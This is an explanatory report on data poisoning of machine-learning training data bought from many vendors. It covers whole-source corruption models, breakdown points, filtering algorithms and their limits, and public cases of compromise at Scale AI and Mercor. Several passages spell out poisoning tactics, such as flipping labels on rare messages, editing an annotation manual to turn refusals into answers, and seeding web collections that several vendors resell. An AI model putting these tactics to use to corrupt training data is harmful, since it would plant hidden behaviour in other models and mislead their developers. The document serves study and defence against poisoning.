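# Do whole-source corruption models fit data vendors that are only partly compromised?

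## What does it mean to treat a data source as wholly honest or wholly corrupted?

Companies that train machine-learning models seldom produce all of their training data. They license text, commission worked examples, and pay people to judge which of two answers is better. Each purchase gives an outsider some influence over the finished model. In data poisoning, an adversary abuses that influence by planting or altering a small number of training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

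Methods for limiting the damage from bad data often assume, when the data come from many suppliers, that each supplier is either entirely honest or entirely controlled by an adversary. This assumption, called whole-source corruption, simplifies the problem and supports strong guarantees about accuracy. Companies that sell data do not obviously fit it. A vendor that has a dishonest employee or copied a tampered web page may deliver 9,990 sound examples and ten bad ones.

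Suppose a buyer has N = 20 vendors and each delivers n = 10,000 examples, for a pool of 200,000. Each vendor is a source, meaning a party that delivers a block of data under one name. Each example is an item, which can be a document, a label, a question with its answer, or a judgement between two answers. Theorists call the block of items from one source a batch. Engineers use the same word for something different, the handful of examples that a model processes in one training step.

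### Counting items or counting sources

Suppose a buyer gets 200,000 items from 20 vendors, and an adversary controls 10,000 of the items. The bad items might be one vendor's entire delivery, or they might be spread evenly, with 500 in each of the 20 deliveries. Either way, 5% of the items are bad. The number of corrupted sources is 1 in the first case. In the second it is either 0 or 20, depending on whether a vendor with 500 bad items counts as honest.

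The share of sources that are wholly corrupted is ε (epsilon), and the share of corrupted items inside an otherwise honest source is α (alpha). In the concentrated case, ε = 0.05 and α = 0. In the scattered case, all 20 vendors are partially compromised, with ε = 0 and α = 0.05.

The older theory of learning from bad data counts corrupted items, because it starts from a single dataset with no internal divisions. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) instead studies a learner that receives N separate groups of items, one from each source, and an adversary that corrupts a fixed share of the sources. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is the standard formal definition of successful learning.) The learner knows which items arrived together, but not which groups the adversary has corrupted.

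### Total variation distance and the breakdown point

Theorists usually measure how far a source's data stray from what they should be with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose vendors sort customer messages into complaints, questions and praise, and the true mix is 60%, 30% and 10%, but one vendor's items show 50%, 30% and 20%. The mixes differ by ten percentage points on complaints and on praise, and by no more than that on any combination of categories, so the distance is 0.10. Halving the sum of the absolute differences, (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 2, gives the same number.

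The measure also gives the fraction of items replaced. As Davies and Gather (2007) point out in *The Breakdown Point*, two datasets of n items that differ in exactly k of them are k/n apart. If a vendor swaps 500 of its 10,000 items for quite different ones, the new dataset is 0.05 from the original.

A method's breakdown point is the share of corrupted data beyond which an adversary can make its answer arbitrarily wrong. Suppose the buyer wants to know the typical length of a good answer and has one figure from each of 20 vendors, all near 200 words. If one vendor then reports ten million, the mean jumps to about 500,000, while the median stays near 200. A single false figure can ruin the mean, so its breakdown point is zero. The median survives nine false figures out of 20 and fails at ten. Some writers define the breakdown point as the largest share a method survives, as in the MIT lecture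 notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), which gives 9/20 for the median. Davies and Gather use the smallest share that ruins the method, which gives 10/20.

No method of this kind can tolerate corruption in more than half of the figures. If ten figures sit near 200 and ten near ten million, you can't tell from the figures alone which ten are genuine. The lecture notes prove this limit for any estimate that shifts with the data, meaning that adding 50 to every figure adds 50 to the answer.

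The breakdown point reflects only catastrophic error, so an adversary can introduce a small, well-placed bias while corrupting a much smaller fraction of the data. It is also defined for estimates that can grow without bound, so an estimated proportion between 0 and 1 can never break down in the strict sense, however wrong it is. The meaning of "one half" also depends on the unit being counted. It is 10 of 20 vendors for a method that takes one figure per vendor, but 100,000 of 200,000 items for a method that takes the median of the whole pool.

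### Who chooses the bad items, and when

How much the adversary knows is a separate assumption from how much of the data is corrupted. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, the adversary knows little. Each item comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − α and from another distribution Q with probability α, so the data follow the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ. The adversary chooses only Q. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes this as simulating an adversary who can add a small fraction of data to the dataset.

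Under strong contamination, the adversary acts after all the honest items are drawn. It reads them all and replaces any αn with items of its choice. Unlike Huber's adversary, it can see the honest items before acting and can remove some of them as well as add bad ones.

Suppose that 40 of a vendor's 10,000 items teach a model to refuse a certain dangerous request, and that α is 1%, which allows 100 bad items. Huber's adversary can add contrary examples, but roughly 40 good ones remain. A strong-contamination adversary can find and replace all 40, then replace 60 other items. An annotator who submits bad work without seeing anyone else's resembles Huber's adversary, while an intruder who can edit the finished file before it ships is closer to the strong-contamination adversary.

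There are also intermediate adversaries. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an oblivious adversary, who must choose which share of the samples to corrupt, and how, before seeing the data. Huber's model also requires the bad items to be independent of one another. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, discuss an adversary who shifts the honest distribution by at most a given total variation distance. This adversary doesn't see the sample either, but is strictly stronger than Huber's because it can remove data as well as add it. Among adversaries who do see the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) distinguishes those who only add, those who only delete and those who replace. Kamath notes that researchers are still studying how much these differences matter.

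The same distinctions apply when the corrupted unit is a whole source. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, extend Huber's model to batches by assuming that each source is independently corrupted with probability ε. A corrupted source can contain any data, including items that depend on each other. With 20 vendors and ε = 0.05, the buyer has one bad vendor on average, with a 36% chance of none, a 38% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

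Konstantinov and colleagues instead fix the number of corrupted sources and distinguish two adversaries. A fixed-set adversary controls certain sources from the start, as when hackers have broken into some of the collaborating parties, and those sources may collude. A flexible-set adversary inspects everyone's data before choosing which sources to take over, up to the fixed number. It is strictly stronger because it can corrupt the vendors whose honest data would have been most useful.

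### Where the whole-source model comes from

Qiao and Valiant (2017) introduced the model in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, and said they knew of no earlier theoretical work that explicitly considered the setting. Their motivating example is a company that uses the messages millions of people type on their phones to learn which word people mean by a given misspelling, or which word tends to follow a given phrase. No single person types enough to answer these questions, so the company has to pool data from many people. People also differ (in Qiao and Valiant's example, some have wider fingers and make different typos), and a small share of the accounts may belong to people who want to embarrass the company, as sabotage or as a publicity stunt. Qiao and Valiant cite the precedent of "Google bombing", the coordinated linking that by September 2006 had made George W.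 Bush's biography the top result for "miserable failure".

In the formal model, at least a share 1 − ε of the sources are good. Each good source draws its items independently from a distribution within a small total variation distance, η (eta), of the target. The remaining sources may deliver anything, and the adversary may choose their data after seeing the good batches. A "wholly honest" source's distribution can therefore still differ slightly from the target, as a wide-fingered typist's might.

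Later work kept this structure but applied it to other kinds of sources. In *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020), the sources are sensors, some of them faulty; texts by one author, some of them misattributed; or users who may deliberately bias their feedback. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) treats a batch as the data on one person's device.

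Treating a source as wholly honest or wholly corrupted is natural for a phone or a sensor. One person holds the phone, and if that person is malicious, everything typed on it is suspect. But a data vendor's 10,000 items may come from several hundred annotators, a few subcontractors and a web crawl. Crowdsourcing, which Konstantinov and colleagues cite as a motivation, is closer to the data trade, but each crowd worker is still one person with one set of intentions.

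*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that every source is wholly honest or wholly corrupted. It lets an ε share of sources be wholly adversarial and, in one of its two variants, also lets the adversary replace an α share of the items inside every good source. A "globally coordinated adversary" sees all the data and coordinates both kinds of corruption.

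The letters in these works collide badly, and α and n are the worst offenders.

| Work | N (sources) | n (items per source) | ε (wholly corrupted sources) | α (bad items in an otherwise honest source) | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant | m | k | ε | none | n is the number of values an item can take |
| Jain and Orlitsky | m | n | β | none | k is the number of values an item can take |
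| Konstantinov and colleagues | N | m | α | none | α is a share of sources |
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues | N | n | ε | α | in their other variant, α limits how far a good source's mean may drift |
| Ng and colleagues | K | n | ε | none | α is a privacy setting |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | one pool | n (whole pool) | none | ε | ε is a share of items |
| Kamath | one pool | n (whole pool) | none | η | η is a share of items, not a drift |

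### Three ways the boundaries can fail to match

Whole-source corruption models assume that everything a vendor delivers is either honest or corrupted. This assumption fails most plainly when a vendor is only partly compromised. Suppose 100 of a vendor's 10,000 items are bad. If the buyer classes the vendor as corrupted, it writes off 9,900 good items, and if each of its 20 vendors has a few bad items, no honest vendor is left. If the buyer classes the vendor as honest, the data it treats as honest include an adversary's work.

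Aliakbarpour and colleagues explain why the 100 items cannot always be counted as part of η, the drift that good sources may show. A bound on total variation distance typically covers items replaced at random. An adversary inside the vendor can read the batch and choose which items to replace, and the remaining items then no longer look like independent draws from any nearby distribution.

Corruption can also extend beyond a single source. One intruder may get into several vendors that use the same annotation software, or several vendors may resell data from the same supplier. Collusion does not violate the model, since a fixed-set adversary may coordinate its sources freely. But a buyer who assumes that vendors fail independently may guard against too few bad ones. If each of 20 vendors has a 5% chance of being bad, the average is one bad vendor, whether or not they fail independently. If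 they do, as Ng and colleagues explicitly assume, five or more are bad only about 0.3% of the time. A common cause, such as a break-in at shared software, can make that outcome far more likely without changing the average.

The labels that tie items to sources may also be wrong or missing. Jain and Orlitsky's misattributed texts are a mild case, because the text is genuine and only the name on it is false. Among vendors, one owner may sell under several names. If a single company owns 11 of the 20 vendors, the buyer sees 20 independent parties and an apparently safe majority, but that company, if dishonest, would control more than half of the sources. Buyers can also destroy the labels by merging all deliveries into one file before anyone checks them, a strategy that Konstantinov and colleagues call naïve but common. After that, they can count items but not sources. The definitions of strong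 contamination in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* include this loss, since the adversary shuffles the dataset before releasing it.

A single event can cause all of these failures at once. Suppose somebody plants ten documents in a web collection, and six of the buyer's vendors each include that collection in their deliveries under their own names. The planted documents then make up 0.1% of each delivery and reach the buyer through six vendors, and the vendor names on the invoices don't identify the collection they came from.

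## What does the assumption make possible when it holds?

If corruption is confined to certain vendors, a buyer can reach an accuracy that no method can reach when the same number of bad items may be anywhere in the pool. With 20 vendors, one of them corrupt, the difference in accuracy can be about a hundredfold.

### A floor that more data cannot lower

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) analyses a learner whose examples may come from an adversary with unlimited computing power and access to the whole history of the learner's computation. As Konstantinov and colleagues summarise the result, if each example has a fixed chance α of coming from this adversary, no learner can get its error rate below α/(1 − α), however much data it collects. When α is 5%, that minimum is about 5.3%.

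One uncommon kind of message is enough for the argument. Suppose 5.3% of customers' messages make a borderline request, which the model should either answer or refuse. The 190,000 honest items include about 10,000 of these messages, all labelled "refuse". The adversary uses its own 10,000 items for the same kind of message, labelled "answer". The pool now holds about 10,000 of each, and it would look the same if "answer" were correct and the adversary had written the refusals. Whichever label the learner chooses, it could be wrong on every borderline message. Doubling the data doubles both counts, so the tie remains.

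*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the same limit in terms of the error rate a buyer wants. A learner cannot reach an error rate of e if the adversary's share of the items is e/(1 + e) or more, so a buyer who wants an error rate of 1% can't get a guarantee if 1% of the items are adversarial. The lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is higher when the adversary can choose which honest items to replace. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz that it is 2α, or 10% in the earlier example, where α is 5%.

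*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts these adversaries with random mistakes, which flip each label with the same probability and do far less damage. If that probability is below one half, many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones on every kind of message.

The floor also applies to simple counting. In *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, Jain and Orlitsky (2019) compare a case where every item has the same value with one where 5% of items have a different value. An adversary who controls 5% of the items can make the first case look like the second. The true shares differ by five percentage points, so any estimate is off by at least 2.5 points in one of the two cases.

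### Why a batch is easier to judge than an item

You can't tell from a single message labelled "complaint" whether an adversary supplied it. A delivery of 10,000 messages is easier to judge because averages over many honest items vary little. If 60% of all messages are complaints, the share in an honest delivery of n messages typically differs from 60% by √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is about half a percentage point for n = 10,000. In general, the variation is of order 1/√n, which is 0.01 for a delivery of this size.

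The buyer can identify and drop a corrupt vendor that reports 30% complaints, because its rate is far from those of the other 19. A corrupt vendor that reports 61% looks honest, but it moves the average of the 20 vendors by only 0.01/20 = 0.0005. The adversary's influence is therefore about ε/√n, where ε is its share of the vendors and 1/√n is how far a vendor can deviate without being detected.

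The assumption can help with as few as three vendors. In an example from Jain and Orlitsky, one of the three is adversarial, and the buyer averages the two figures that are closest together. If the adversary's figure is one of them, it must be close to an honest vendor's, so the average is still about as good as one honest vendor's figure. With large deliveries, the error can be much smaller than the minimum possible when bad items are scattered across vendors, even though a third of the data is bad.

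Qiao and Valiant proved that a buyer can learn the distribution of any discrete quantity, such as the mix of message types, to within an error of order ε/√n. (All rates here omit constants and logarithms.) In the running example, that is 0.05/100 = 0.0005. If the same 10,000 bad items could be anywhere in the data, the error would be of order 0.05. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, note that the minimum error is again of order ε when each source delivers only one item, because a batch of one carries no extra information.

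Nobody can improve on ε/√n by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many vendors. Qiao and Valiant's proof constructs two worlds whose deliveries look identical after corruption. Suppose complaints are 60% of messages in one world and 60.05% in the other. That 0.05-point gap is about a tenth of the normal variation between deliveries of 10,000 messages, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of deliveries is about 0.04. An adversary who controls 5% of the vendors can hide that difference, so the buyer cannot tell which world it is in. If the gap were half a point, the distance would be about 0.4, far more than 5% of the vendors could hide.

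Even the average of 200,000 wholly honest items is off by about 1/√200,000 = 0.0022, which is more than four times the error the corrupt vendor adds. For a buyer of this size, the main benefit of whole-source methods is that one bad vendor adds little to the error that would exist anyway.

### When a few items carry much of the average

A share must lie between 0 and 1, so no single item can have much effect on it. A document's length, its price, and the size of the adjustment it makes to a model have no such limit. They may be modest for almost every item and enormous for a few. If the buyer knows only that the variance is bounded, a share ε of corrupt vendors can cause an error in the mean of order √(ε/n), rather than ε/√n. In the example, this is √(0.05/10,000), or about 0.0022 standard deviations.

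The difference comes from rare, extreme items. Suppose one item in 200,000 has a value of about 447 standard deviations and the rest are ordinary. The variance can still be about 1, because 447² is about 200,000, but the extreme items shift the mean by 447/200,000 = 0.0022. A pool of 200,000 items will contain about one of them, so typically one vendor in 20 delivers such an item. But a corrupt vendor could also have planted it. If the buyer discards the vendor, it may discard part of the true mean, and if it keeps the vendor, it may accept a forgery. More vendors would not help the buyer tell which is the case, because one in 20 would still hold an extreme item, whether by chance or by forgery.

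Ng and colleagues derived how the error from contamination changes as extreme items become rarer. They assume a bound on the average of |X − mean|^v, where X is the value of an item. A larger v means thinner tails, and v = 2 bounds the variance. Their result is for squared error, and its square root is the larger of (ε/n)^(1 − 1/v) and ε/√n. They attribute the first term to contamination in the tails of the distribution and the second to contamination in its main bulk. For v above 2, the tail term is larger when ε is below about n^(1 − v/2), and the bulk term is larger above that.

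The table gives the values of these formulas at ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000. The column for scattered items uses the known results that Ng and colleagues cite for Huber's model.

| Assumption about honest items | One wholly corrupt vendor in 20 | 5% bad items anywhere in the pool | Sampling error with no corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1.5 (variance may be infinite) | 0.017 | 0.37 | 0.017 |
| v = 2 (bounded variance) | 0.0022 | 0.22 | 0.0022 |
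| v = 2.5 | 0.0007 | 0.17 | 0.0022 |
| v = 3 | 0.0005 | 0.14 | 0.0022 |
| Normal (bell-shaped) distribution | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0022 |

Corruption error and sampling error match at v = 2 because, if exactly one of N vendors is corrupt, ε = 1/N and so √(ε/n) = 1/√(Nn). A bound with v = 3 is enough to reduce the corruption error to 0.0005.

The estimator that achieves these rates works in two stages. It first takes a vote among the averages of half the vendors to choose a narrow interval for the mean. It then takes the other vendors' averages, moves any that lie far from that interval to its edge, and averages the results. For normally distributed data, the interval is about 1/√n wide, so a corrupt vendor in the second half can move the answer by at most its share of that width. The method does not need to know ε for such data, but with heavier tails the settings that achieve the rates depend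 on it. Either way, the guarantee requires the number of vendors to exceed some multiple of log(Nn), which is about 12 here. Ng and colleagues do not specify the multiple, so it is unclear whether 20 vendors are enough.

### How an algorithm finds the bad vendors

Qiao and Valiant's most accurate method had to estimate the probability of every possible set of values, so its running time was exponential in the number of values. Its guarantee also covered only ε below 1/900. Chen and colleagues, and independently Jain and Orlitsky, looked for faster methods. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm runs in polynomial time, which grows only as a power of the problem's size, and its guarantee holds for ε up to 0.4. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes their algorithm as a combination of two older ideas, filtering out outliers and a fast approximation for a matrix problem.

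Suppose 19 vendors report about 60% complaints, 30% questions and 10% praise, while the twentieth reports 50%, 30% and 20%.

The algorithm first computes a corruption score for each vendor. For a given set of values, say complaints alone, it uses the median of the vendors' shares to estimate the unknown true share. A vendor within 3√(ln(6e/ε)/n) of the median scores zero, and any other vendor scores the square of its distance from the median. In the example, this threshold is about seven percentage points. The odd vendor is ten points from the median, so it scores 0.10² = 0.01. Nearly all honest vendors score zero.

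Next, the algorithm has to find a set of values on which the scores are high. Three message types give only eight sets to check, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2^50,000. Honest vendors naturally vary more on some sets than on others, so the algorithm can't just pick the set on which vendors disagree most. Instead, it looks for a large gap between the actual variance of the vendors' shares around their average r and r(1 − r)/n, the variance that chance alone would produce. Without corruption, the two are nearly equal. The odd vendor lowers the average share of complaints only to 59.5%, which hardly changes r(1 − r)/n, but it makes the actual variance about 20 times larger. An approximation method by Alon and Naor can quickly find a set whose gap is at least 0.56 times the largest one.

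The algorithm then removes vendors at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores on that set, until the total score is below 20 times the most that honest vendors could plausibly contribute. While removal continues, honest vendors account for at most a twentieth of the total score, so each removed vendor is corrupt with probability at least 0.95. The algorithm will sometimes remove an honest vendor, but it removes far more corrupt ones.

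The algorithm repeats these rounds until the largest gap it can find on any set is small, then returns the average of the remaining deliveries. Some corrupt vendors may still be included, but if the two variance estimates agree closely on every set, those vendors must be close enough to the median that together they can shift the result by only about ε/√n.

The constants are a problem for small buyers. The removal threshold in the proof is about 0.0116 for the example, so the filter would keep the odd vendor, which has a score of 0.01. The proven error bound, 100ε√(ln(6e/ε)/n) in summed absolute differences, is equivalent to a total variation distance of about 0.06, while merging all the deliveries without any filter would let one bad vendor cause an error of at most 0.05. With a million items per vendor the bound would fall to 0.006, so it becomes useful for large deliveries. The theorem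 also requires many vendors, about 400 with three message types and a constant of 1.

In Jain and Orlitsky's tests on simulated data, the algorithm did much better than these constants suggest. They chose the parameters using a small simulation. In one test, each vendor delivered 1,000 items and 40% of the vendors were adversarial. The algorithm came close to an "oracle" that knew which vendors were bad, while simple merging did an order of magnitude worse. The algorithm still recovered the distribution with good accuracy when 49% were bad. Jain and Orlitsky also varied how far the adversary's data lay from the truth and reported the worst case for their method. The most damaging data lay at an intermediate distance, because data far from the truth were easy to detect and data very close to it did little harm. In all of these tests, the bad vendors' batches were wholly corrupt, so the results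 are not evidence about vendors with a few bad items.

### Learning a classifier from many vendors

Buyers of training data usually want a model that makes good decisions, and an accurate table of proportions is only a step towards that. For this more general problem, Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best classifier in its class as long as fewer than half of the vendors are manipulated. Each vendor's delivery must keep growing, but the number of vendors can stay fixed.

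Their method measures the discrepancy between every pair of vendors. For a given classifier, it takes the difference between the error rates on the two vendors' data. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all classifiers the learner might choose. If it is small, training on one vendor's data instead of the other's would make little difference. The algorithm keeps each vendor that has a small discrepancy with at least half of the others, and trains on all the data from the vendors it keeps.

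The proof has two parts. First, every honest vendor passes the test. Honest vendors all sample the same distribution, so with enough items their error rates agree closely for every classifier at once (uniform convergence), and because they are a majority, each has enough close neighbours to pass. Second, a corrupt vendor can pass only if its data are close to an honest vendor's. With nine corrupt vendors out of 20, each needs ten close neighbours but there are only eight other corrupt vendors, so at least two of its neighbours must be honest. For every classifier, the error rate on its data then differs from the true error rate by at most about three times the normal variation, so including the data does little harm.

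For many common kinds of classifier, the resulting excess error (the gap between the learner's error rate and the best possible) is of order 1/√((1 − ε)Nn) + ε/√n. In the example, that is about 0.0028, compared with 0.01 for training on one honest vendor. Honest parties therefore gain by pooling their data even if one party in the pool is malicious. The learner doesn't need to know ε. Against a flexible-set adversary, who picks its vendors after seeing all the data, the proven bound is weaker, with the fourth root of ε in place of ε. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect the weaker bound is an artefact of their proof.

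The analysis ignores how much computation the method needs. The discrepancy is a maximum over every classifier in the class, which a buyer cannot calculate for a large language model. The theorem shows that vendor names contain enough information to make learning possible, but it does not provide a practical filter for large models.

#### Why merging fails

Suppose the buyer merges all deliveries into one file and applies a robust training method that ignores which vendor supplied each item. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any such method and any delivery size, there is a problem on which the error exceeds ε/(8(1 − ε)), about 0.7% in the example, with probability above 1/20.

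The proof adapts the argument about borderline requests. Suppose 2.6% of messages are rare, so the 19 honest vendors deliver about 5,000 of them in total. The corrupt vendor counts them and fills half of its own delivery with 5,000 rare messages that have the opposite label. In the merged file, the two labels are tied on the rare messages. If the vendor names are kept, the fraud is obvious, because 19 vendors each have about 260 rare messages labelled one way and the remaining vendor has 5,000 labelled the other way.

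In this construction the adversary can corrupt only one fixed vendor, yet it still defeats a learner that sees only the merged file. So the gain requires the learner to use the vendor names, not just a restricted adversary.

#### Why more vendors need not help

The size of each delivery, n, also limits how far the error can be reduced. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any method there is a problem on which the error exceeds ε/(8n) with probability above 1/20, where ε is the share of corrupt vendors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of vendors, so if 5% are always corrupt, going from 20 vendors to 2,000 leaves it unchanged.

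Here the adversary exploits a message so rare that the honest vendors who deliver it don't outnumber the corrupt vendors. For each honest delivery that contains the rare message, a corrupt vendor submits a copy with only that message's label flipped, and the buyer can't tell which of the two is genuine. With more vendors, more of them have the rare message, but the adversary also has more vendors to copy them with.

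In the example, this lower bound is about six errors in ten million decisions, well below the 0.0005 in the upper bound. For some problems the known lower bound is higher. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a proof by Yin and co-workers that estimating the mean of normally distributed data spread over many machines has an error of at least order ε/√n.

The limit matters more for buyers who rely on many small contributors. Ng and colleagues found that when deliveries differ in size, the most informative group of similar-sized sources determines the achievable accuracy, up to logarithms. Suppose the buyer supplements its 20 vendors with 100,000 freelancers who supply ten items each, and 5% of the freelancers are corrupt. The extra million items would bring no real improvement, because the error from contamination for the freelancers alone is 0.05/√10, or about 0.016, while the buyer could already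 reach 0.0022 with its vendors.

### What the proofs rely on

The details differ, but these guarantees depend on the same few conditions:

1. Fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. As with the median, ten corrupt vendors out of 20 would leave the buyer unable to tell which half is genuine. If each of 20 vendors were independently corrupt with probability 0.05, the chance of ten or more corrupt vendors would be about one in a hundred million. A recent defence for fine-tuning, *Defense via Consensus* (2026), replaces the majority with a plurality. It requires that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one.

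2. Honest batches are clean, or nearly so. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources sample exactly the same distribution. Other results allow each honest source to drift by up to η, but the drift adds directly to the error. In *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, the bound is of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n) + η. A drift of one percentage point would be 20 times as large as the 0.0005 from the corrupt vendor. Edits that an adversary makes inside an honest batch cannot always be counted as drift of this kind.

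3. Honest batches are independent of one another. The proofs need this to show that honest vendors cluster tightly around the truth and that their errors cancel when averaged. Vendors that resell the same material would agree with one another whether or not the material was sound.

4. The source labels are correct. Every method described here, from the median of vendors' shares to the discrepancy test, needs to know which items arrived together. *Defense via Consensus* makes this an explicit assumption, which it calls "attributable sources", and gives contracted vendors and licensed providers as examples of where it holds.

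## How are data vendors compromised in practice?

Data vendors pay thousands of contractors, run software that other people wrote, and copy material from the public web. In the publicly known cases, the compromise began with one of these three. No public case appears to involve a vendor that set out to poison everything it sold.

Most of the reporting concerns two companies. Scale AI uses gig workers to label data and write examples for AI developers. Mercor recruits specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, for similar work. The rest of the evidence is research showing that outsiders could tamper with public datasets and that a model can pass its behaviors to another model through the data it generates.

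| Where the fault lay | Case | Did anyone alter training data? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contractors | Spam in Scale AI's work for Google, 2023–24 | Bad items entered the vendor's pipeline; Scale denies that they reached customers | Internal documents, former contractors |
| One project | Scale AI project files open to anyone with the link | No known change, though outsiders could edit some files | Journalists read the files |
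| A whole firm | Break-in at Mercor, 2026 | No public sign of it | Company statement, lawsuits, hackers' claims |
| Public web material | Expired web addresses, timed Wikipedia edits | No; researchers tested the attacks without touching the public data | Demonstration |
| A shared model | Traits passed on through model-written data | Yes, in the laboratory | Experiments |

### Contractors who submit junk

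Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises what *Inc.* magazine found in internal documents it obtained in 2025 about Scale AI's work for Google. Scale was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with authorities in various fields to help train Google's AI systems. During 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, which included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes" (explanations written by a chatbot instead of the worker).

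The spammers were independent contractors on platforms that Scale owned, such as Remotasks and Outlier. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid because reviewers could not catch them all, and that some whom Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that nobody checked the degrees.

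Scale disputes the story. A spokesperson told *Inc.* that it was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents show safeguards that removed spam "before anything goes to customers". The two accounts agree that spam entered Scale's pipeline but differ on how much reached customers. Landymore's account doesn't give the share of bad items before or after review, so it doesn't provide a value for α.

A small group of dishonest workers can noticeably affect a delivery. Suppose 300 annotators contribute equally to a vendor's 10,000 items, and 15 of those annotators submit junk, producing 500 bad items. If reviewers catch and replace four-fifths of the bad items, 100 remain, and α is 1%.

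The spammers' motive was money. Unlike a poisoner, who picks items for their effect on the model, a worker who types gibberish to collect a fee doesn't care what the model learns. The damage is therefore more like that of random mistakes, which correct items can outweigh.

Model-written answers fit that description less well. If 15 workers paste the same question into the same chatbot, they may all submit the same wrong answer, and the buyer will see 15 matching answers that all came from one source. Scale's staff evidently worried about such work, because the company advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT-written text.

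### When a whole project goes wrong

Bad workers may be concentrated in one part of a vendor's output. The former manager told *Inc.* that the Scale team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, who then spammed all of the tasks. If this is accurate, one team's output was mostly junk while other teams' output may have been sound.

An average over the whole vendor hides such a pattern. Suppose a vendor delivers ten projects of 1,000 items each, and 80% of one project is junk, so α is 8% across the delivery. If the buyer knows which project each item came from, they can discard the bad project and lose only 200 good items. If they know only which vendor the items came from, they have to either accept all 800 bad items or discard the whole delivery, including 9,200 good items.

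Scale also tried to remove spammers by country. According to Landymore, memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule also excludes honest workers in those countries, and spammers can evade it by using a VPN to hide their location.

Everyone on a project also relies on shared files. Business Insider found that Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI from public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, including internal instructions, training data and project materials, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could also edit some of the files.

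That reporting gives no indication that an outsider changed anything, so the established harm is a leak. But if one of the editable files had been an instruction manual, someone could have changed its rule for borderline requests from "refuse" to "answer". Every honest annotator on the project would then have mislabelled those requests, and the vendor would have had no dishonest worker to find. The mistakes would also have been consistent, making them harder to notice than gibberish and more useful to an attacker.

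### A break-in at a vendor

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect applications to AI services. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, LiteLLM's maintainers said that the attacker had taken over one of their accounts and that the attack probably originated in Trivy, another piece of software used in LiteLLM's release process. The malicious versions stole login credentials from any system that installed them, including Mercor's.

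Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with outside security firms, including Google's Mandiant. It said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. It also described the effect on customers' information as very limited, and said that the attackers had not reached any employee data.

Other parties describe a larger loss. Lapsus$, an extortion hacking group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the group posted samples that included internal Slack messages and videos of contractors interacting with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed that the material was authentic. Fortune (2026) noted unconfirmed online reports that datasets belonging to Mercor's customers, and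 details of their secret projects, were also exposed. Lapsus$ has reason to exaggerate the loss to get a ransom, while Mercor has reason to understate it to keep its clients.

By 23 April, Mercor also faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. They also accuse Mercor of training client models on material that other companies may own. If true, some of what Mercor delivered originated elsewhere. Mercor strongly disputed the claims and called them speculative.

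The commercial consequences are also in dispute. Meta told the Journal that it had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. In July, the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described the breach as having cost Mercor its business with Meta. But Mercor said in its June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Both accounts can be true only if Meta resumed its work with Mercor or Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

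These accounts all describe information being copied. Mercor's statement does not mention any change to training data, and the samples Lapsus$ posted show no sign of one. The incident is evidence that an outsider can get into a major data vendor's systems, but not that anyone has poisoned data that way.

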